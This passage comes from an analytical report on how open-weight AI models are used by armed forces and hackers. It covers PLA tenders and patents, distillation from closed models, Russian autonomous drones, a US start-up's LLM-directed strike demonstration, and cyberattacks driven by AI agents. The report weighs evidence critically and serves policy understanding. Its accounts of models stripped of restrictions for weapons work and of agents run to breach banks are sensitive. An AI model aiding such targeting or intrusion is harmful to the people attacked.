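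One objection to this advice is that it would speed up the arms race GovAI describes. Better American drone models would give China and Russia more reason to build their own, and could put autonomous weapons into use before anyone has agreed on limits. In *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones*, Gordon (2026) calls for restraint instead, arguing that people need to act now that armies are using AI-guided drones in war.

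GovAI replies that the safety concerns are valid, but that companies should at least weigh them against the risks of refusing. If they refuse, US forces may rely on less reliable American models or on Chinese ones with unacceptable vulnerabilities.

This reply shows that refusing can do harm, but not that it does more harm than a faster arms race. A Chinese developer could use the same reasoning to justify helping China's army. The reply is most persuasive if armies will deploy autonomous drones anyway, as GovAI expects, because more reliable models could then prevent some mistaken attacks. But it may be hard to tell which models are more reliable. TechSpot reports that Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thinks the United States needs military AI to stay competitive but warns that its reliability is hard to verify.

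If companies do decide to help, the specialised models GovAI suggests would be safer to lose than frontier models. An enemy who recovered the weights from a crashed drone would gain less from a small model built for one purpose.

### Why armed forces absorb AI slowly

Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, examined why the US military is slow to adopt AI, using autonomous drones as his example. He drew on his service and on interviews with officials, companies, academics and people with experience in Ukraine. He identified eight barriers: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. He now works at GovAI, so his study is not fully independent evidence for GovAI's views.

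These barriers can delay even a programme with support from senior leaders. In 2023, the Pentagon promised that its Replicator initiative would deliver thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the August 2025 deadline, it had delivered only hundreds of drones. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each and had performed poorly in Ukraine. Two officials blamed bureaucracy, including a requirement to use existing contracts. Limited manufacturing capacity also held back production.

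Militaries do not always use the systems they receive. The US Army spent about a decade pairing its Apache helicopters with the Shadow drone, but the Shadow took too long to launch and could not handle as much wind or rain as the Apaches. Some units deployed without it, and one company commander said they had more reliable and more lethal reconnaissance systems available. Officers had little incentive to report the failure, and the Army kept publishing praise for the pairing. During fighting with Yemen's Houthi forces in 2024, a warship's captain postponed an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat.

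Ukraine has reduced some of these delays. Its approval process for unmanned systems took one to two years before 2022 and now takes as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler that his unit stops using anything that fails. This works for cheap drones with human pilots. But faster approval has not made the available autonomous systems as good as people, so Ukraine still trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025.

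The United States can also move quickly. SpektreWorks, a small company, won a contract in summer 2025 for a low-cost attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed, and US forces were using it in combat less than a year later. Steckler expects a major war to remove many political and bureaucratic obstacles. But a war would not quickly produce American replacements for Chinese batteries and other parts.

These findings do not apply directly to other states. China makes more than 80% of the world's commercial drones, so industry is less of an obstacle there, but the PLA's reluctance to delegate decisions may be a greater obstacle. Once a capable model is available, a country that already builds drones in large numbers and accepts frequent failures could field it sooner than the United States could.

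### What would make the forecast wrong

The forecast would be too early if models shrank more slowly than they have recently. Small models might match today's frontier models on tests but lose more of their ability than those models do in unfamiliar surroundings. High memory prices could also keep the better modules out of cheap drones, and 智东西 mentions them as a reason for customers to choose the smaller T3000.

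A shortage of data could delay reliable performance even after capable models fit on drones. *Computing on the Fly* (2026), a research roadmap from the Computing Research Association, explains that flight tests are expensive and dangerous, and that developers can't safely cause many of the failures they need to study. The roadmap allows four to six years to develop systems with which small teams could safely supervise large fleets of drones. This estimate is longer than GovAI's partly because safe supervision of a fleet is a higher standard than fitting a model on a drone.

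Capable models would fit on drones earlier than forecast if hardware improved faster than GovAI assumes. CRA points to falling weight and power needs, better batteries and more efficient processors. Software can also reduce hardware needs. According to 智东西, Nvidia's new tools let two makers of humanoid robots cut their memory use by 15 GB and switch from 64 GB modules to 32 GB ones. A sudden advance in training small models would bring the date still closer, and an open release would let many states benefit at once.

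Some states may not need today's frontier ability. *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (Downing, 2026) describes a Swedish start-up's attack drone that uses a small AI model to pick and bomb its own targets without outside communications. For a task that narrow, an army can use models that already fit on small drones. GovAI's dates matter more for missions that require the drone to interpret unexpected events and make a new plan.

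## What papers, patents and tenders show about military use

Armies began adapting open models years before a highly capable one could run on a drone. Six Chinese researchers described the first well-documented case, a chatbot called ChatBIT, in 2024. ChatBIT answers questions about military intelligence and does not control weapons. Most later documents are also about software for offices and headquarters, though a few describe language models that would direct groups of drones.

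### ChatBIT and other military uses of Llama

*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a model meant to answer questions about intelligence from public sources without inventing facts. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 13 billion parameters on about 100,000 dialogue records they had collected online. Two of the six authors worked for the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body, and three at the Beijing Institute of Technology. The only grant the paper lists came from a Beijing science fund.

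Accounts differ on which Llama model the researchers used. A Reuters report in The Japan Times says Llama 2, but the abstract of their paper names LLaMA-13B, a first-generation model. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, also says Llama 2 but cites the February 2023 paper in which Meta introduced the first Llama. The abstract is the better authority. If it is right, the model was 16 months old when the researchers' paper appeared in June 2024.

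The abstract compares ChatBIT only with Vicuna-13B, another chatbot built on Llama, and not with GPT-4. Cheung repeats a claim, qualified with "allegedly", that Vicuna reaches 90% of GPT-4's performance. Readers may see that figure wrongly attributed to ChatBIT.

ChatBIT beat Vicuna by 2.4 points on a measure called BLEU and by 1.6 to 3.2 points on three versions of another, ROUGE. Both measures count the words or phrases that a model's answer shares with a reference answer. In its simplest form, ROUGE is

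recall = reference words found in the answer / all words in the reference.

If the reference is "The laboratory is in Maryland", the answer "The laboratory is not in Maryland" scores 100% because it contains all five words, although it is false. Fine-tuning on military dialogue could therefore raise the scores just by teaching the model to phrase its answers like the references. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ChatBIT is more accurate and reliable than Vicuna, but these measures can't establish that.

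Cheung describes two examples from the full paper. ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory's work when asked about it, and Vicuna did not. ChatBIT also gave a fuller explanation of a Chinese method for evaluating weapons. These examples are a little more informative than the scores, but the researchers chose them, and they don't show how often ChatBIT is wrong.

Another Llama experiment came closer to an adaptive agent. Researchers at AVIC, China's state aircraft manufacturer, used Llama 2 in a simulation of aircraft jamming enemy radar. The language model set the overall strategy, and faster agents trained by reinforcement learning adjusted to the opponent's moves. Cheung reports that this combination raised the agents' reward by about 25–31%. The designers of a simulation decide what earns a reward, so the result does not mean that the same percentage more aircraft would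 survive. The arms maker Norinco explored using Llama 2 to control simulated troops in training exercises.

Chinese researchers complained that Llama contained little military knowledge and had been trained on too little Chinese text. The second problem mattered much less once Chinese companies released strong models of their own.

### What a document can prove

A PLA unit that wants software publishes a request, chooses a bidder, pays for the work, tests the result and perhaps gives it to troops. Most public documents come from the first two stages. CSET examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests and warned that they "do not reveal whether the proposals produced workable solutions that were adopted".

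Most of the requests CSET examined in detail had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none of the 9,000 requests was for a major weapons system. CSET thinks many were for prototypes, and that the PLA may have expected little from each one. The collection contains no classified documents, so it may omit the most advanced projects. Outsiders can't check CSET's reading of individual requests, because the documents are no longer online and CSET withholds the references.

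| Document | What it is good evidence of | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | What researchers tried and how they tested it | Whether it works outside the test |
| Patent | An idea that someone wanted to protect | Whether anyone built it |
| Tender | What a unit wanted to buy | Whether anyone delivered it |
| Contract award | Who received money, and for what | Whether the product worked or troops used it |
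| Company publicity | What the company wants buyers to believe | How the product performs |

### DeepSeek in China's tenders and patents

In October 2025, Reuters reviewed hundreds of Chinese papers, patents and procurement records (NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* carries the full report). A dozen PLA tenders from that year indicated the use of DeepSeek's models, and one referred to Alibaba's Qwen. Two dozen tenders and patents concerned drones that would recognise and track targets or fly in formation with little human help.

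A patent filing from Beihang University, known for its military aviation research, is the most relevant to coordinated weapons. It describes using DeepSeek to improve a drone swarm's decisions when targeting "low, slow, small" threats, a military phrase for drones and light aircraft. Reuters reported no test results, and universities that filed the patents did not answer its questions.

The PLA has also requested a system that would use DeepSeek to command a "cluster" of unmanned vehicles, according to *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick of CSET. So at least one university and one military customer have wanted an open-weight model to help direct a swarm, but neither document proves that such a swarm exists.

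Norinco unveiled a vehicle called the P60 in February 2025. The company said that it was powered by DeepSeek and could carry out combat-support operations autonomously at 50 kilometres per hour. It is unclear what DeepSeek's model does in the vehicle. DeepSeek's best-known models at the time handled text, not camera images, so other software probably did the steering, and the language model may have interpreted orders.

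Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. The comparison is odd because it gives the planners about 17 seconds for each scenario, too little time to study the terrain and the forces on both sides. The system would have to assess about 208 scenarios a second, which sounds more like a conventional simulation than a language model reasoning about each battle. DeepSeek may have set up the scenarios or summarised the results. The claim is also only about speed and doesn't show whether the assessments were good.

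*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) identifies dozens of procurement documents over six months with explicit requests for tools based on DeepSeek. If "dozens" means 90, that would be 4% of the number of AI-related requests in CSET's collection, which averages about 2,250 every six months. This is a fairer comparison than one with all notices on the PLA's platform, which posts around 25,000 a day, or about 4.5 million in six months. Ninety would be one in 50,000 of those.

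Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts that Cheung and Lau identified. One of the largest went to 100 Trust, a Shanxi company that makes computers with Huawei chips. Much of its revenue appears to come from defence contracts for AI hardware, worth tens of millions of renminbi. These contracts are good evidence of defence spending on AI hardware, but the same computers could run many models other than DeepSeek.

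PLA experts disagree about DeepSeek. Supporters say it uses less energy than comparable models and is small enough for drones. One paper puts it at an eighth of the size of GPT-4, though OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size. Other experts consider DeepSeek's R1 too big for small vehicles and recommend the "more compact" V3, but DeepSeek built R1 from V3 and both have 671 billion parameters. Even at 4 bits each, the parameters would take up about 336 GB, far more than the 128 GB of memory on Nvidia's high-end robot computer. These experts probably had not tried to install either model on a drone, unless they meant one of DeepSeek's smaller models.

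The critics' complaints are better evidence that someone has tested the models. According to Cheung and Lau, V3 sometimes gave unstable or risky tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Defence institutes found in their evaluations that response times fluctuated and that results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress. They also used small samples, so their findings are tentative too.

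Much of the demand is for routine work. McFaul and Bresnick cite an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek system that would translate, answer questions and write documents, as well as analyse flight paths and compare images. A language model can save staff a lot of time on these tasks without changing any weapon.

The documents also show that military researchers who use open models still need chips to run them. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which are under US export controls, for research using DeepSeek and Qwen models. Reuters found 35 patent applications from military-linked universities that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chips and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. McFaul and Bresnick use such records to argue for tighter chip controls. Nvidia told Reuters that small quantities of old chips enable nothing new and that China has enough domestic chips for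 military purposes.

### Closed models as teachers

Chinese military researchers also use models whose weights they can't download. In July 2026, a second Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents found widespread use of distillation (carried by Aaj TV as *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). Sunny Cheung of Jamestown had analysed more than 60 of the papers, and Reuters found about two dozen more cases.

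In one paper, researchers from PLA Unit 96941, which works on military intelligence and cyber warfare, considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They therefore used GPT-3.5, a closed OpenAI model, to summarise software code, trained a Chinese model on the summaries, and ran it entirely inside military networks. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a system that monitors social media. Anthropic says it does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, but this restriction did not stop the researchers from getting what they needed.

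Two other projects involved weapons more directly. In 2024, the PLA's National University of Defence Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model for drones. The smaller model could analyse live video and support navigation and targeting even when communications were cut. The Academy of Military Science ran a distilled target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines.

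Reuters does not name an American model as the teacher in either project. Engineers routinely use distillation to compress their own large models, so the drone work is evidence of skill in shrinking models but not of copying from American companies. The cases in which American models are named involved summaries and text classification.

Those cases still make the distinction between open and closed models less sharp. The model that a state trains on a closed model's answers will often be an open one, because training needs access to the weights. Vicuna, for example, was Llama trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT. One of the models in the PLA laboratory's request for H100s, "DeepSeek-70B", is probably a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. A policy that treats open and closed models as separate risks will miss the ways a state can use them together.

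A state can gain only a limited amount this way. Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the AI data company Sapien, told Reuters that distillation transfers selected abilities and does not make a state independent of frontier AI. Cheung is more worried and says Chinese military scientists are systematically capturing the reasoning steps of Western models for use in surveillance, cyber warfare and tactical decisions. But GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku were cheap, older models by the time of the review. Copying how a frontier agent carries out a long plan would be much harder than copying how a small model labels social media posts.

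In January 2026, researchers at the PLA's Army Engineering University raised the same worry about the PLA's own models. They warned that outsiders could reconstruct a model's abilities without access to its parameters, and proposed ways to make its public answers less revealing.

### The House committees on China's military

On 20 November 2026, two US House committees released a joint report that contains newer procurement records. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes the main ones.

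| Date of notice | Models | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Run on a military office network and adapt to local needs |
| January 2026 | Qwen and DeepSeek | Development work for an "intelligent command information system" |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Build software and AI agents on a network with no internet access |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Write and check medical records and assist doctors |
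| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | Support simulated attacks on a cyber range |

The May notice is the most relevant to adaptive agents. It shows that part of the PLA wants to build agents with models that no outside company can monitor or switch off. It also names model families. A unit that has prepared its network for Kimi could install a stronger version when Moonshot publishes one, as Moonshot did twice later that year. If the PLA has built such systems, some of its software could improve with little extra work each time a company releases new weights.

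McFaul and Bresnick give a date of March 2025 for a cyber range notice with the same wording, "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The PLA may have published two notices, for one project or for different ones, or one of the dates may be wrong. Counting notices to measure demand therefore risks counting the same project twice. The committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

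The committees also reported that people associated with the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, several times, most recently in August. Their bureau is thought to handle signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not report what the visitors discussed.

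Using an open model doesn't require its developer's cooperation. An army can download one without the developer's knowledge, so a tender that names Kimi is no evidence that Moonshot helped. Airbnb, which runs customised Qwen models on computers in the United States, told the committees that it had neither paid a Chinese developer nor signed a commercial agreement with one. Regular meetings between Zhipu and a cyber unit would be stronger evidence of cooperation than tenders, if the committees are right about who the visitors were and why they came. A State Department spokesperson told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' questions about military use.

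The report is a political document. Its chairmen are both Republicans, and the press release from the House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. The report is mainly about those companies, and according to Smalley, its 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative. The published annex on Zhipu takes up less than a page, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's contents list. A separate annex is classified, so the public cannot judge whether it contains better evidence. None of this makes the procurement records false. CSET and Jamestown independently found similar records, but the claim about Zhipu lacks such support.

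China's government had already rejected the distillation accusation on which much of the report relies. In July, Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026) quoted the commerce ministry as saying that the American threats lacked factual and legal grounds and were a form of "AI hegemony". Moonshot denied building Kimi K3 by distillation and credited its own innovations. In September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) reports that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, had not read the accusations but attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation. None of these replies addresses the PLA's tenders, and China's defence ministry did not answer Reuters' questions about the tenders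 in 2025.

### Open models on American military networks

American forces want open models for some of the same reasons. CSET's *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025), which summarises a WIRED article, reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss models drew significant interest from the US military and its contractors, who wanted AI they could customise and run offline. According to an extract from the article in Briefly, OpenAI's earlier tools had not been an option because they were accessible only over the internet. Contractors can install gpt-oss on government servers with no outside connection. Russia also builds on open models, so their appeal is not limited to one political system.

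Like the Chinese tenders, this shows interest in the models but not what they have achieved in service. The Pentagon also has an alternative to open models, because it has signed deals for classified work with seven companies. According to erhuve's *OpenAI reaches deal to deploy AI models on U.S. DoW classified network*, they are OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, xAI and Reflection. A closed model can therefore run on a secret network if its developer agrees. Open weights remove the need for that agreement, which the Pentagon could lose, as its dispute with Anthropic showed. The PLA could make similar arrangements with Chinese companies, so its use of open models doesn't prove that it needed them to be open.

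American forces also face a legal limit that the PLA does not. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* notes that Congress has banned the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek. The House chairmen want to extend federal restrictions to other Chinese models and keep them out of federal contract work. If Congress agrees, federal contractors could not use the strongest open models now available, while a PLA unit could still download gpt-oss.

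## What has been seen in combat and in cyberattacks

Wrecked drones and hacked computers are better evidence of what has been used than tenders and patents, which record what armies hope to build. Russia has probably sent drones into combat that choose their own targets, and hackers linked to Russia, China and North Korea have used open language models. But the Russian drones appear to run narrow computer-vision software rather than language models. The only known case of an open language model directing weapons is an American company's demonstration against an empty truck.

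### What wreckage can prove

The fullest public study of AI in Russian drones is Kateryna Bondar's report, which CSIS published in April 2026. Bondar compared Russian policy documents and official statements with posts from more than 150 Telegram channels, some of them closed groups of engineers and volunteers who build equipment for the army. She checked these sources against interviews with Ukrainian military personnel and foreign experts, and used no classified information.

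It also used a Ukrainian military intelligence database of more than 5,350 electronic parts recovered from Russian weapons. Bondar picked out 705 drone parts that could support AI: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. More than half came from American companies and less than 9% from Chinese ones. The count includes every processor that could in theory run AI, so it is better evidence of where Russia's electronics come from than of how much AI its drones contain.

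Wreckage can show what a drone carried and sometimes what software it ran. It is a poor guide to how well the drone works, because attack drones that hit their targets usually destroy themselves, and engineers mostly examine those that crashed or that Ukraine brought down. Most of this evidence also comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in drawing attention to the danger of Russian drones and the Western parts inside them.

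### The V2U drone

The V2U is a Russian attack drone that CSIS considers likely to be fully autonomous. The strongest evidence is that the V2Us Ukraine intercepted in October and November 2025 had no modem or other means of outside communication. Those intercepted in June and July had modems for the mobile phone network, through which an operator could have reached them. If the later drones were fully autonomous, nobody could have steered them after launch, and Ukraine had no control signal to jam.

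A missing modem does not prove that the drone chose its target, since a cruise missile can also fly without an operator to a place that someone selected beforehand. CSIS's evidence for target selection is the V2U's onboard computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin, along with its software and behaviour. The software reportedly includes a trained version of YOLOv5, a neural network that finds objects such as vehicles in camera images. With this computer and software, a drone could search an area and attack whatever matched its training. CSIS gives no figure for how often the V2U attacks the right target, but says Russia has kept developing it despite civilian casualties.

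In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS treats this as a decision by the group, but V2Us intercepted over the following two months still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the seven drones. The same incident in November would have been much stronger evidence of a group decision.

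V2U drones fly in groups of six or seven. When air defences shoot one down, the others take evasive action and regroup. CSIS suggests that the drones keep track of one another by using their cameras to recognise markings painted on the wings. The study's summary presents this coordination as observed behaviour, but its main text says the explanation is inferred. The markings might only help ground crews tell the drones apart.

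Even if CSIS is right about the markings, keeping formation is only a small part of what a coordinated weapon system must do. Drones that coordinate only by sight can avoid collisions and react when one is lost, but dividing targets among them would be hard.

The V2U reportedly runs software built on YOLOv5, which is literally an open-weight model because its developer, Ultralytics, published the weights in 2020. But YOLOv5 can't interpret an order, write code or revise a plan. Its largest version has fewer than 150 million parameters, while the open language model GLM-5.2 has about 5,000 times as many. CSIS mentions no language model on the V2U.

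The V2U is therefore evidence that freely available AI can make a weapon more dangerous, but not that recent progress in open language models has done so. Its vision network is older than ChatGPT. Better language models might have helped engineers write the rest of the drone's software, but there is no public evidence that they did.

### Swarms and smart munitions that Russian companies advertise

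Russian companies have claimed more than Ukrainian observers can confirm. Since 2021, the drone maker Kronshtadt has promoted a plan for a large uncrewed aircraft, Grom, to direct up to ten smaller ones and reassign their tasks in flight. In 2023, the company said it would develop swarm software with another manufacturer, and Grom was still in development a year later. Nothing Ukrainian military personnel told CSIS confirmed that Russia had used such a swarm. CSIS argues that a working swarm would probably have appeared by now, because Russia readily tries out unfinished systems in combat. That inference is fair, although outsiders could miss a small trial.

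Video evidence is also hard to interpret. ZALA Aero, another Russian company, reported that its Lancet attack drones had hit fast Ukrainian naval drones. Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one strike thought that a person had steered the Lancet until impact. But a Lancet operator has described an AI feature that he can switch on for the final approach. Lancets may therefore be manual in some attacks and partly automatic in others, and it may not be possible to tell which from a video of the hit.

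The AI that Russia uses most widely is simpler. Once an operator has selected a target, a drone called Molniya can keep following it if the radio link fails. The software follows a moving shape that stands out from the background, without identifying what it is. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and about 400 Lancets in September 2025. The first Molniyas cost about $300 each and a Lancet about $50,000, so price probably explains much of the difference.

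T2COM (2025), a US Army command, describes Russia's use of AI-enabled weapons as "varied, but insufficient", with mixed results. It also reports that Russia has adapted drones to use machine learning for swarming. CSIS's findings only partly support the swarming claim, because the evidence that V2U drones coordinate is indirect and there is no confirmed use of Kronshtadt's system.

### Where Russia uses open language models

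Bondar's finding that Russia builds on open models such as Llama and Qwen rests partly on an earlier report in the same series, CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*. Its summary describes Russian military AI as "heavily reliant on open-weight models". But the main text's evidence on language models comes mostly from civilian job advertisements, which showed that large Russian companies tended to use domestic models, such as GigaChat and YandexGPT, while start-ups and research groups chose open foreign ones.

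From this, CSIS predicts that the armed forces will probably adopt the same tools. The prediction is reasonable because Russian defence organisations already prefer software that runs on their own computers, but it is weaker than evidence that a military unit uses an open language model. CSIS found no public evidence of formal partnerships between major Russian technology companies and the defence ministry for this purpose, and no certified military text-analysis tool in operational use.

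Russian military specialists see a similar gap. On a nine-point scale of technological readiness, they rate the army's image and sound analysis at 6 to 9 and its language processing at 1 to 3, the early research stage. The language ratings may already be out of date because open models have improved so fast. There is demand for language tools, since commanders spend more than 55% of their time during planning and operations drafting, presenting and approving documents. The first widespread military use of language models in Russia may well be paperwork. Many of the Chinese tenders were also for paperwork tools.

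Conventional software has already made Russian strikes much faster. With Glaz/Groza, a drone operator marks a target on a screen, and the software calculates its coordinates and how the artillery should aim. According to CSIS, this cut the time between detection and impact from hours to a few minutes. Carnegie AI Safety imagined a similar gain from drones directed by language models. An army that has not yet digitised this work can get much of the speed without a language model.

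Russia is also collecting data that could make later models more useful. In mid-2025, Defence Minister Andrei Belousov ordered a database of the losses that Russian drones inflict. A ministry video showed software that links footage to individual operators and stores it for AI training. CSIS regards the video as probable propaganda, so the system may work less smoothly than the video suggests. If it does work, Russia will be able to fine-tune open models on combat recordings that it could not have downloaded.

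### Partial autonomy in Ukraine

CSIS based its 2025 study of Ukraine on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It concluded that no drones in the war could yet pursue a goal independently in complex, unpredictable conditions. Ukrainian drones could perform particular tasks, such as recognising equipment or flying the last stretch to a target, but people decided whether to attack.

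Autonomous navigation, one of those limited functions, raised the share of drones that hit their targets from about 10–20% to 70–80%. An army therefore needs fewer than two drones per hit on average, down from five to ten. This agrees with CSIS's statement that one or two drones can now do the work of eight or nine.

The benefit is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Some of the people CSIS interviewed sell these systems, and the Ukrainian forces count a strike within a "reasonable radius" as a success, even if it isn't a precise hit. CSIS describes the improvement as three to four times, although its own ranges imply 3.5 to eight times.

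In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. People controlled the machines remotely, so the operation was not autonomous. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it built. The study's examples end in 2024, and the numbers and the rules on human control may have changed since.

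Ukraine's engineers also rely on free software, including open-source tools for computer vision, so open AI has helped both Ukraine and Russia. As far as outsiders can tell, it has mostly given them the ability to detect and track objects.

### A language model directs a strike

Scout AI, an American start-up, has demonstrated a system much closer to the one that worries analysts. At a test site in California, its Fury Orchestrator software received a written order to send a ground vehicle to a checkpoint and use two drones to destroy a blue truck 500 metres east of an airfield. A model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and assigned tasks to models with about 10 billion parameters on the vehicle and the drones. These smaller models sent commands to the machines' control software.

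The vehicle drove to its position and released the drones. One of them flew to the unoccupied truck and detonated an explosive charge. TechSpot reports that no human intervened. Scout AI's chief executive, Colby Adcock, says in New Atlas that the software "keeps the human at the center". Both descriptions can be true, because a person chose the truck before the mission began and the agents then found and destroyed it. A V2U that attacks any vehicle matching its training has a wider choice of targets, although its software is far simpler.

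The large model, which Scout AI has not named, was open, and the company had removed its restrictions. It is less clear whether the smaller models were also open. The demonstration is the best evidence that an open-weight model can do the planning and delegation that a coordinated weapon system needs. Scout AI did not have to train a large model from scratch or persuade the developer of a closed one to allow weapons work.

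These model sizes are realistic for military hardware. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights of a 10-billion-parameter model take up 5 GB and those of a 100-billion-parameter model take up 50 GB. The larger model could run on a computer at the site, so the company would need neither an internet connection nor a remote data centre.

But this was a company's demonstration in which the order identified the target and no opponent tried to hide it. One success doesn't show how often the system would fail, or whether it would replan sensibly if the truck had moved or a jammer had cut the links. Scout AI expected to need at least another year to develop the system before deploying it. The company had four contracts with the US Defense Department and was competing for another to control a swarm of drones.

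The table compares who chooses the target in each of these systems and what the AI contributes.

| System | Who chooses the target | What the AI does | Type of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molniya | The operator | Follows the target if the link fails | Basic machine vision |
| Lancet | The operator | Can guide the final approach | Vision networks |
| Most Ukrainian AI drones | The operator | Recognises objects, navigates, follows a target | Small vision models |
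| V2U | Probably the drone | Searches, recognises and selects | Reportedly YOLOv5 |
| Scout AI's test | A person, in the written order | Plans, delegates, finds the target and attacks | Large open model directing smaller ones |

### Malware and espionage with open models

The use of open language models is better documented in hacking than in combat. In July 2025, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported on malicious software called LAMEHUG, which hackers had emailed to Ukrainian officials. On an infected computer, the program sent written requests to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, and ran the commands the model returned, which gathered information about the computer and collected documents. CERT-UA linked the attack to APT28 with moderate confidence. Western governments attribute that group to Russian military intelligence.

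LAMEHUG did little that required an open model. It reached Qwen through the online service of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so blocking that connection would have disabled the part that depended on the model. The hackers wrote the requests to Qwen in advance, and a competent programmer could have written the resulting commands directly. The program did not use the results of one step to plan the next, so it was not an adaptive agent. It matters mainly because a group linked to a state was trying out an open model in a real attack.

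A campaign discovered in 2026 came closer to using an agent. According to the security company Deepwatch, suspected Chinese state-sponsored hackers attacked government systems, supply chains and financial infrastructure in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. They used the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro for reasoning and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to carry out commands. thenote.app's *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* describes what appears to be the same operation and credits its discovery to researchers at Hunt.io, who came across 13 servers in Hong Kong in June while tracing other hacking infrastructure.

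The hackers found DeepSeek V4 Pro useful despite its weak results in long hacking exercises, perhaps because a person could step in when it got stuck. It is also hard to credit open weights alone, because the software that turned the model's reasoning into actions came from an American company that sells closed models.

North Korean hackers are a better example of what only open weights allow. The South Korean security firm Genians found signs that Kimsuky, a group linked to North Korea, had used and experimented with language models on its own computers. NDTV's *North Korean Hackers Develop AI Tools To Automate Cyberattacks* reports that the group had set up software for running models locally and for searching documents. It could therefore analyse stolen files without sending them to an outside AI company. Genians also found frameworks for building agents, which show what the group was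 preparing to do but are weaker evidence that an agent has carried out an attack.

### The attacks on South Korean banks

The most damaging of these attacks came to light on 30 September 2026. Hackers had broken into at least seven South Korean financial institutions and exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026). Shinhan Bank alone reported about 25,000 affected customers, and the exposed data included their names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits.

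CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) identified the attacker's servers. ARTEX is a Chinese program that uses AI agents for penetration testing, in which security specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. CrowdStrike found that the attacker ran it mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The attacker also used the open model GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6 in separate Claude Code sessions. The evidence is unusually direct because the attacker left session histories and configuration files in open directories, as Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) recounts.

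Much less is known about the attacker. CrowdStrike thought the person probably spoke Chinese, because of the prompts and the choice of ARTEX. In one session, the attacker asked for help with a résumé for a security researcher from a university in Guangdong. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the attacker first entered a birth date that implied an age of 19, then gave the age as 26. The résumé may be false. Police were still considering whether one person or an organised group was responsible, and most of the internet addresses they had traced were used to hide the attacker's real location.

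The motive is also uncertain. Lee reports CrowdStrike's view that the attacker was financially motivated, while Bot Mutiny relays a report that the records showed no specific plan to make money. The two accounts may be compatible, since someone could want money without having worked out how to get it. The attack shows what an AI hacking tool can do in practice, but neither account links it to a government, so it is not evidence of a state operation.

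South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said that AI had made it easy to hack without specialised skills. The attacker's carelessness fits this claim, but skilled hackers are sometimes careless too. To measure what the AI added, investigators would need to know which steps the agents completed alone and which the attacker directed.

Open weights may also have mattered less than the use of DeepSeek suggests. CrowdStrike thought the attacker had probably reached the model through a reseller instead of running a private copy. The reseller may have hosted the model itself, which the published weights made possible. But if it passed requests on to DeepSeek, the attacker was using the model much as a customer uses a closed one, and DeepSeek could in principle have cut off access.

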